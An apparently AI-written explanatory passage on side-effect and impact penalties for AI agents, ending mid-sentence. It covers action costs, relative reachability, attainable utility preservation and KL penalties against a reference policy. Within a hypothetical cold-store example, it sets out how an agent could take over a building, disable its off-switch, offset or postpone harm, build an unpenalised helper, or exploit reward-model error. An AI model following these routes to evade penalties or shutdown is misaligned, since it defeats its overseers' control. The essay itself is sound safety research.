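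A low number of calls is also weak evidence that a charge has any effect. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that agents which reason about images almost entirely stopped using their tools under ordinary reinforcement learning, while their accuracy rose. Removing the tools from the start led to lower final accuracy, so the agents had apparently learned something from the calls they later stopped making. They might not have learned it if they had been charged for calls from the start of training.

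### Charging for edits

When a language model repairs code, a natural measure of intervention is how much of the code it changes. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, describe a function with a one-line bug. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and a routine for resampling curves, although a one-line fix passed the same tests. Zhu and colleagues then planted small bugs in working programs, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. For each repair, they calculated the excess edit, which is the fraction of the code the model changed minus the fraction the smallest repair changes.

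They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.1 minus the excess edit for a repair that passes the tests, and −0.2 for one that fails. A correct repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores worse than a wrong one. Tested on types of bug that it hadn't met in training, the model gave these results:

| Reward used in training | Repairs that pass | Average excess edit |
|---|---|---|
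| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Small edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Both | 78.2% | 0.050 |

In this case restraint did not reduce correctness. The same model also made smaller edits when repairing real bugs in Java, a language that the training didn't include, changing 35 tokens per repair instead of 52 with almost the same pass rate (7.0% against 7.4%). The middle row looks like an exception to the inaction trap, since one might expect a model rewarded only for small edits to return the code untouched. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the way they built the data, in which the correct repair is always small. A designer can't count on the correct repair being small in other settings.

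*CROCODIL* (2026) multiplies a score for similarity to the original code by a score for passing the tests. A tiny edit that achieves nothing therefore scores zero, and the designer doesn't have to decide how large an edit must be to count as badly as a failure.

A simple instruction can also reduce over-editing. When Zhu and colleagues told models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and settings, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. Much of the over-editing seems to come from a misunderstanding of what the user wants, so a designer might try correcting that before adding a penalty.

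### Minimal intervention as a result of optimisation

Control engineers have charged for action for decades. In optimal control, the standard cost at each moment has a term for being in the wrong state and another for effort. In the simplest case it is

qx² + ru²

where x is the distance from the target, u is the strength of the control signal, and q and r are weights. The controller is whatever rule makes the expected total as small as possible.

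*A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) used this framework to explain why people reach the same goal reliably but hardly ever with the same motion twice. A controller that minimises such a cost corrects only the deviations that interfere with the task.

For example, suppose two hands have to meet, and it doesn't matter where. The penalty is the square of the gap between them plus the square of each hand's corrective movement. If something pushes both hands 3 cm to the right, the gap is still zero, so neither hand should correct. If something pushes only one hand 3 cm away from the other, the best response is for each hand to move 1 cm towards the other. This leaves a gap of 1 cm and a total penalty of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, compared with 9 for doing nothing. In Todorov and Jordan's simulation of a similar task, two points always stopped close together,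 but where they stopped varied widely from trial to trial.

They prove the principle for a broad class of problems. The best control signal is proportional to the slope of the expected remaining cost, so the controller doesn't correct a deviation that leaves that slope at zero. Unnecessary corrections raise the expected cost because effort carries a penalty and because stronger signals to the muscles are noisier, so correcting a harmless deviation can introduce a harmful one. The noise would favour restraint even without the effort penalty.

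So an agent can intervene minimally because it optimises thoroughly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants efficient behaviour, but it offers less protection than the principle's name suggests, because the cost function alone determines what counts as interfering with the task. In the cold store, the other tenants' heating isn't part of the proxy. A controller that follows the principle has no reason to disturb the heating for its own sake, but it also has no reason to restore it afterwards. If cutting off the heating helps to steady the warehouse's temperature, the principle doesn't prevent the controller from doing so.

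The formula for the charge also affects whether the controller makes many small corrections or a few large ones. If the charge is the square of a push's strength, one push of strength 10 adds a charge of 100, while ten pushes of strength 1 add only 10 in total, so this formula favours many gentle corrections. A flat charge of c per action favours a single large push, which adds c, over ten small ones, which add 10c.

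### Few actions can have large effects

This preference for a few large actions becomes dangerous when the task goes on for a long time. The table of options for the cold store counted each choice once, which made the takeover's 20 actions look like a lot, but the store has to stay cold every day. Suppose adjusting the thermostat takes one action a day, rebuilding the controller takes 5 actions and then 0.1 a day for maintenance, and taking over the building takes 20 actions, after which the system runs itself.

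| Days | Adjust daily | Rebuild, then maintain | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 8 | 20 |
| 150 | 150 | 20 | 20 |
| 365 | 365 | 41.5 | 20 |

Adjusting needs the fewest actions for up to 5 days. From day 6 rebuilding needs fewer, and beyond 150 days the agent that minimises its actions takes over the building.

Raising the charge makes this worse. If all three methods keep the store equally cold, the takeover scores 21.5c more than rebuilding over a year, so its lead grows with c. A high enough charge will make the agent give up and let the store get warm, but taking over is the last of the three methods it abandons. Discounting helps only if the agent is fairly short-sighted. With no end date, the takeover scores higher than rebuilding when the daily discount factor exceeds about 0.9933, which corresponds to looking roughly 150 days ahead.

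The example is invented, but the incentive is general. An agent penalised for each action has a reason to do setup work that removes the need for more actions later, and gaining control over its surroundings often does this.

What counts as one action is also largely a matter of convention. In the shell benchmark that Li and Shi used, a single command can delete an entire directory tree, and a single call to a Python interpreter can run a program of any length. An agent penalised for each call therefore has a reason to pack more into each one. To penalise the effects of those commands instead, the designer has to measure how they change the world, which counting actions doesn't do.

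## Charging the agent for its effect on the world

An impact penalty charges the agent for how much it changes the world, however few actions the change takes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state departs from the baseline state and β is the penalty weight.

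Subtracting a penalty for irreversible changes from the agent's reward, instead of forbidding such changes, allows it to do tasks that require them. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but a robot crossing a room can go round a vase and take only a little longer. With a suitable weight, the penalty is larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the large gain from making the omelette.

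The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure d. A poor choice of either can make the agent do harmful things that it would not have done without a penalty.

### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. This works well if nothing else changes the world. Otherwise the agent is also penalised for changes that people make, so it has a reason to prevent them.

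Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant to show this. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room to a goal square. The agent can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With no penalty, it usually left the dish alone. When it was penalised using either of the paper's two main measures, with the starting state as the baseline, it learned to take the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the sushi once the customer has eaten it. In the cold store, the same baseline would give the agent a reason to stop customers from collecting their goods.

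A natural correction is to compare the world with how it would be by now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for it. But this baseline can encourage the agent to undo its own good work. In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase differs from the baseline and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

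*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a baseline that removes this incentive. The agent compares the result of its latest action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

This stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so the comparison shows little change. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, so the agent never incurs a penalty for the breakage.

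### When stopping is itself dangerous

The last two baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent then incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Similarly, if a compressor fails in the cold store, letting the stock spoil counts as no impact, while repairing the compressor counts as a large one.

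For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline such as following the road, but note that a designer can't easily define this without referring to the task. Krakovna described a more general version of the problem in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, saying that the real world lacks the well-defined no-op that toy environments usually have.

One alternative baseline is the least harmful action available. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the choice with the fewest ethical violations as its baseline in text adventure games that always require the player to choose something. Finding that choice requires a way to count violations, so the designer must already have defined, at least in part, what is harmful.

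Another baseline is the world in which nobody deployed the agent, which differs from one in which the agent is switched on but idle. If the cold store had no agent, human operators would be running it, and they would repair the compressor. A designer whose agent has replaced people should probably use this baseline, although the designer must then predict what those people would have done.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the no-agent world to judge agents instead of training them. They call the value of that world, by the designer's true preferences, the baseline value V₀. An agent that achieves less than V₀ has done harm. To measure how much, they add a second reference point, V⊥, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants, such as a world arranged at random. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for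 η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

so a robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but its η is close to zero.

They illustrate this with a small grid in which V⊥ is 0 and V₀ is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the good state people have already put the grid in, and about 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze the grid in its starting state would therefore achieve 4.1, which makes it 0.47-catastrophic even though it has broken nothing. This is a toy example, but it shows that the starting state can be a very poor baseline when people are still improving things.

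As Marklund and colleagues note, research on side effects uses inaction differently, as the baseline for measuring and penalising change. An impact penalty can apply to improvements as well as damage, whereas V₀ counts only what makes things worse. However, calculating V₀ requires the designer's true preferences, so it can help someone judge an agent but can't replace the penalty in a training signal.

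### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues found that this fails because it doesn't distinguish small damage from large. Breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred, because either makes the baseline unreachable.

Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

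d(s; s′) = (1/N) × the sum, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and N is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In a discounted version, R shrinks as the number of steps needed to get from s to x grows, so the penalty also covers changes that are slow to reverse.

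For example, suppose a room has two places where the agent can stand and one vase, which is either whole or broken, so there are four possible states. The agent can reach all four from the baseline. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the agent goes round the vase instead, the penalty is 0.

With two vases there are eight states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. With a hundred vases, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking them all. The penalty therefore increases with the damage, but breaking the other ninety-nine vases adds less than breaking the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if the designer knows which states people value.

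Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these figures, compared with the no-op:

penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

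The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the task reward, λ is the penalty weight and the scale can be the sum of the Qᵢ(s, no-op). The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers really want. Turner's reasoning is that breaking expensive equipment interferes with a great many goals, so an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the right one.

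The cold store shows how this works. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, none of which mentions the other tenants, and suppose the agent could achieve the following on each of them after each option:

| Option | Proxy score | Warm the loading bay | Cut the power bill | Keep the agent running | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Adjust the thermostat | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
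| Rebuild the controller | 10 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Take over the building | 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The scale is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. With λ = 5, and treating each option as a single decision, the four options score 0, 7.83, 9.5 and 7. The agent therefore rebuilds the controller, which is the best option for the owners. It does so for any λ between about 2.2 and 30, but below 2.2 it takes over the building. The designer still has to choose λ without knowing the takeover's proxy score.

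The takeover incurs a large penalty here because it makes the agent much better at everything. If the penalty counted only decreases, as relative reachability does, the takeover would incur no penalty and would score highest at any penalty weight. Turner gives a related reason for counting increases as well as decreases. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage it from resisting correction. However, counting increases also penalises improvements that people would welcome, such as the lower power bill that the new controller makes possible.

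### The gridworld and SafeLife experiments

The early tests used gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. Krakovna and colleagues compared every combination of three baselines and three measures. In their main test of side effects, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere it can be moved back from. Penalising the agent for losing the ability to return to the baseline failed with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to take the longer route. Across all the tests, these two measures did best with the stepwise baseline.

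They tried eight penalty weights for each combination and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. This is a fair test of what each design can do, but someone designing a real agent has no such measure for choosing the weight.

Turner tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, each with one characteristic mistake. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase and then destroy it, or block a pallet on its way to someone. There were 30 auxiliary rewards, generated at random. Turner then changed one design choice at a time:

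| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Full method | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Starting state as baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Never having acted as baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Counts decreases only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
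| Looks one step ahead only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Some of these gridworlds exist to expose known faults, so passing all five shows only that the method avoids those faults. Turner also expected relative reachability to pass them all if it used the same baseline and counted changes in both directions. The improvement therefore seems to come from these two choices, not from replacing states with goals.

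However, goals are much easier to scale up than side-effect penalties. The exact form of relative reachability is impractical outside small grids because it compares every pair of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead uses SafeLife, a benchmark introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) and based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Green cells don't affect its reward, and the side-effect score measures how far their final arrangement differs from the one that would have arisen without the agent.

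Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward, generated automatically. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

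On the one task in which new cells appear at random, the agent earned 111% of PPO's reward with 39% of its side effects. Results on the other three tasks were more mixed. On the easiest, the agent earned slightly more reward than PPO with 28% of the side effects, although in a separate run of tests on the same task it had just over half of PPO's side effects. On a version with more green cells, it had 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward. On the remaining task, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects.

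A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented side effects better on those three tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it. On the task with random new cells, the agent trained with this penalty usually wandered about without earning any reward, as expected given the problems with using the starting state as a baseline.

The researchers also tested the agents in the environments they had trained in. Side effects tended to increase when they used more environments, though the penalised agents still caused fewer than PPO. When the penalty weight was too high, the agent stopped moving.

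### Impact penalties for language-model agents

Recent work applies the same idea to agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati keep Turner's formula but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score. The agent picks the action a with the highest

U(s, a) − λ × the sum, over all overseers i, of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is overseer i's score and a₀ is the baseline action.

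They also adjust the penalty weight while the agent runs. After each step,

new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target)

where the loss is 1 for a full violation and 0 for none, and the target is the violation rate that the designer is willing to accept. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, one violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe steps to cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below the target, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the baseline action is always safe and that the system finds out about each violation.

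They tested this on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, one of the text adventures in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which human annotators have labelled unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for matters such as harm and honesty. The averages over ten runs of 100 steps were:

| | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
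| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

About the first 40% of the reduction did not lower reward, but further reduction did. This removes much of the guesswork from choosing a penalty weight, provided the harms are small and frequent. The method learns from violations, so it offers little protection against a harm that only has to happen once, such as the takeover in the cold store. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to rare catastrophes.

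*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests a penalty for harming third parties. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and one needs a change to a file the other owns. Such requests should go through a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. The file's owner often makes the change anyway, as a favour. In these tests, the obvious change always breaks software belonging to an absent team, but a careful alternative would satisfy the request without breaking anything.

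With the penalty, the prompt told the agents that everyone in the shared channel would lose 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. The share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks in which the owner did a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The experimenters also tried giving the agents reports of earlier breakages without deducting points. Multiplying the two percentages for each condition gives the number of favours of each kind per 100 tasks:

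| | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 34 | 43.5 |
| Penalty | 17 | 53.5 |
| Report of failed tests and files responsible | 21 | 61.5 |
| Report that also identifies the exact edit | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and safe ones became more common, so the agents mostly found better ways to help instead of withdrawing. One of the exceptions was a task in which the owner made a safe change to a file when there was no penalty, but under the penalty approved the same proposal and then didn't edit the file.

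The detailed report prevented almost as much harm as the penalty and preserved far more of the useful help. If agents cause damage through ignorance, their designer should probably try telling them about the damage first. The penalty condition also told the agents how many points they had lost and why, so some of its effect may have come from that information. The penalty was only a rule in the prompt, and the experimenters tested it on one model, GPT-6-Luna. These figures provide little evidence about what a model would learn if it were trained with the same penalty.

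### Getting round the penalty

An agent that seeks the highest total has a reason to look for changes that the penalty doesn't count. Offsetting is one way to do this. The stepwise baseline seemed to have solved the offsetting problem, but Krakovna has since changed her mind because that baseline also discourages offsetting that people want.

Her example on AXRP is an agent that has to leave the house to go shopping. Once it opens the front door, the default becomes an open door, which may let in wind or burglars. Closing the door then departs from the default, so the agent incurs a penalty. If the baseline were instead the world in which the agent had never acted, closing the door would bring the world back towards it.

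Krakovna therefore prefers a baseline closer to never having acted, and would rely on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. If the agent earns reward at every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for rescuing it, it loses reward by breaking the vase afterwards. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this is hard to do for ambitious tasks. An agent that cures cancer changes the world mainly by letting people live longer, and the designer would have to include all such benefits in the reward to stop the agent from cancelling them. Krakovna agreed that this was an open problem. She suggested resetting the baseline once the agent has finished its task, but called the idea a bit hacky.

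Krakovna's later work bases the penalty on why side effects matter: somebody may want to do other things in the same place afterwards. The agent receives extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. By itself, this reward would bring back the sushi problem, since a future task might involve the sushi. So the agent earns credit for a future task only if a second, imaginary agent that had done nothing so far could also complete it. Krakovna proved that under this rule, when nothing happens by chance, an agent with no task of its own does best by doing nothing.

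Chance makes this harder. For example, a customer might have a 10% chance of coming in to eat the sushi. The agent should leave the dish alone if the customer would have come, and should not destroy it if the customer would not have. This requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened on that particular day, not with an average. That is possible in a simulation, which can replay the same random numbers, but not in the real world.

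Delaying is a second way for the agent to avoid much of the penalty, as Turner's off-switch example shows. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step on which the agent is still running, and the agent will be shut down permanently unless it disables the switch within two steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 on this auxiliary goal. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore 1, but it should be about 250.

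The fix is to look further ahead. Turner's planning agents simulate taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compare the result with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still running in one simulation and off in the other, so the full 250 counts. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing at a single future moment misses anything that happens later, so they add up the differences over all future steps, discounted by a factor γ per step. But an effect that starts n steps from now counts for only γⁿ of its full size. With γ = 0.99, damage that starts 500 steps later counts for less than 1%, so an agent that can choose when the damage happens gains by postponing it. Looking ahead also requires a model of the world, and both teams gave their agents a perfect one.

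Building a helper is harder to prevent. Turner's penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it can leave out what another system does on the agent's behalf. Suppose the agent in the cold store installs a second program, which takes over the building's control system and uses it to keep the warehouse cold. The penalty is 30 if the program obeys the agent, because the agent's figures for the three auxiliary goals each rise from 10 to 20. It is zero if the program ignores the agent's orders and leaves it as capable as before, because the figures stay at 10. The tenants are equally badly off in both cases. Relative reachability is even easier to evade because it penalises only lost options, and an obedient helper removes none.

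The stepwise baseline makes the problem worse. Once the helper is running, it would continue even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes everything the helper does.

The agent can't build anything in any of the gridworlds, so these experiments don't test whether it would build helpers. But language-model agents already get things done through one another. In the main experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, an owner did at least one favour outside the review process in 58.8% of runs across four models.

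Their penalty also suggests a repair, because it charges every agent in the channel for harm to the absent teams, whoever caused it. Acting through someone else then saves nothing. However, agents that pay for what others do also have a reason to interfere with them, as in the sushi restaurant. Another possible repair is to compare the world with one in which the agent never acted, where the helper doesn't exist, and to measure what *other people* can still do. The tenants' loss of heating would then count. But the designer would have to say who those people are and which of their abilities matter. (An agent that builds a successor with no penalty at all raises the separate problem of self-modification.)

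### Can a penalty ignore human values?

Impact penalties appeal to people largely because they seem to avoid the need to describe what people want. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, conjectures that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent able to do useful work. Any two of these properties are easy to combine. For example, if the penalty for doing anything exceeds every possible task reward, the penalty is safe and independent of human values, but the agent is useless.

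Shah acknowledges not having proved the conjecture. The main argument for it is that the size of a change does not determine how much it matters to people. Filan gives the example of a butterfly whose wingbeat changes all the weather on Earth a year later. An agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city also changes the weather. The two changes may be equally large physically, and the second is a disaster only because of what people care about.

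Krakovna agrees that a useful measure independent of values is probably impossible, but doesn't think this matters much. She thinks the designer can bring in some information about human preferences, either through the features the measure uses to describe the world or by giving some options more weight than others. She is unsure whether this is any easier than teaching the agent human values in general, but she thinks a separate term for low impact would be easier for people to inspect.

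Turner replied that it was too early to call the goal impossible. Impact measures had recently overcome several problems that had looked insoluble, and he thought premature claims of impossibility had been part of the difficulty. He also argued that attainable utility preservation takes some account of human values without anyone programming them in. If people would switch the agent off for doing something they hate, doing it would greatly change what the agent could achieve afterwards, so the penalty would be high.

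Shah accepted that this helps, but pointed out that the more the method relies on it, the less independent the method is of human values. It also works only if people find out what the agent did and can still respond. The absent teams in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues could do neither. Turner says in his thesis that the work does not provide a reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

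The best evidence for Turner's side is SafeLife, where an auxiliary reward not designed to protect the green cells still protected many of them. But nothing in SafeLife resembles a catastrophe, and Shah's conjecture is about preventing every catastrophe, not reducing average damage. The more recent designs also fit Shah's view. Overman and Bayati needed a count of ethical violations and overseers that judge harm and honesty, and Choudhury and colleagues needed tests that show when an absent team's software has stopped working.

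A designer should therefore expect to specify at least part of what people value. This may be much less than a full account of human values, since people who disagree about much else can often agree on what would be a disaster.

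## Charging the agent for departing from a reference policy

An impact penalty requires a measure of how the world has changed, and designers seldom have a good one. It is often easier to compare the agent's behaviour with behaviour that people already accept. The designer chooses a reference policy and penalises the agent for departing from it. Developers of language models have used this penalty for years, so researchers know far more about how it works and fails in practice than they do about the other two penalties.

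### The objective and its solution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to raise the reward model's score. The score is reliable only for text similar to what people compared, so developers penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point, which serves as the reference policy. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, set it out, training tries to maximise

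average score − β × KL(p; p₀)

where p is the policy in training, p₀ is the reference policy and β is the penalty weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p; p₀) = the sum, over all responses y, of p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y))

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as p puts more probability on responses that are rare under p₀. A policy that always gives the response y has a divergence of log(1/p₀(y)). That is 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the reference policy gives y once in 100 times, and 9.2 nats if once in 10,000.

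The best policy has a simple formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix the prompt and write R(y) for the score of response y. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

R(y) − β × [log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log p(y) = log p₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

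p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the divergence from this target. The best policy therefore doesn't always give the highest-scoring response. It keeps every response that the reference policy might give and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. (Since the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, it is a separate question whether the whole objective still counts as a reward.)

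### The cold store again

Applying the formula to the cold store gives these probabilities:

| β | Wait | Adjust | Rebuild | Take over | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% | 3.0 |
| 8 | 26% | 56% | 16% | 2% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 15% | 61% | 20% | 3% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1% | 55% | 34% | 10% | −2.7 |
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 41% | 34% | −28.2 |

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, gives a rule that explains the pattern: the odds between any two options change by a factor of exp(score difference/β). The reference policy takes over once for every 40 times it adjusts the thermostat. Taking over scores 4 points more, so at β = 1 its odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and it becomes more common than adjusting the thermostat.

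The penalty helps very little here. The average true value peaks at about 3.6, near β = 8, while the average proxy score keeps rising as β falls. Improving the reference policy helps far more. If the designer cuts the reference policy's chance of taking over from 1% to 0.01% and raises its chance of waiting by the same amount, then at β = 1 the agent takes over in 0.5% of cases and the average true value is about 8.1. If the reference policy never takes over, the agent never does either, however small β is.

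The charge penalises unusual behaviour, so it amounts to a demand for minimal intervention only if the reference policy is itself restrained. In the cold store, always waiting has a divergence of 0.7 nats and always taking over has one of 4.6. But if past operators had rebuilt the controller 90% of the time and waited 1% of the time, the charge would encourage meddling, because always waiting would have a divergence of 4.6 nats and always rebuilding the controller would have one of 0.1.

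In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that KL penalties have worked for language models where the reference policy already performed well enough. For tasks without such a policy, they correct the reward instead. People compare the agent's behaviour with that of a mediocre reference policy, and the system learns from these comparisons where the proxy reward was too high.

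### Rare responses with enormous scores

The formula for the best policy assumes that Z is finite, but Kwa and colleagues study cases where it isn't. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and ask how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that when the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference policy.

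Their construction makes very rare, very high-scoring responses slightly less rare. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average score by about 15 points at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses, it gains the same 15 points at a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. Raising β doesn't prevent this, because the policy can always move to rarer, higher-scoring responses. If those scores consist almost entirely of error, the true value hardly changes.

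If the tail is instead light, with the chance of exceeding t equal to e⁻ᵗ, the same two policies each gain 10 points with a divergence of about 10 nats, so going to greater extremes does not reduce the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β raises the average true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. But independence is a demanding assumption. It fails, for example, when a reward model makes large errors in both directions on mediocre answers and none on excellent ones. The model's scores are then right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers that it overrates.

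The reward models they tested seem to be light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a chat model. A search for high-scoring text found an input that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that used this input 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, at a divergence of 13 nats. So the catastrophic case probably didn't apply to these models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Other rewards may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. Capping a trading agent's reward would remove the tail, but it would also teach the agent to ignore the size of its largest losses.

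### A copy of a trusted policy

The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate careful human operators. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model constrains the agent only weakly, even if people trust the operators themselves.

Part of the problem is that a chain of small divergences can produce a large one. Suppose the cold store's operators never took over the building, and the reference policy's 1% chance of doing so is a copying error. An agent that takes over 1% of the time can have zero divergence from the reference policy but infinite divergence from the operators.

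Copying errors matter most in new situations, where the imitator has little evidence about what the operators would do. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that the operators behave as recorded until the first power cut and then do whatever maximises the proxy score. Records from before the first power cut fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the hypothesis that the operators carry on as before, so the relative weight of the two depends only on the length of the extra code needed to describe the switch. The agent can therefore wait for a power cut and then maximise the proxy, and its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit set by the length of that code, however long the agent runs afterwards.

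More records help, because the simplest events that haven't happened yet become harder to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic classifier. Mixtral supplied the student's replies and served as the reference policy. The experimenters gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, rather than penalising divergence, and built the network so that it could not exceed the budget.

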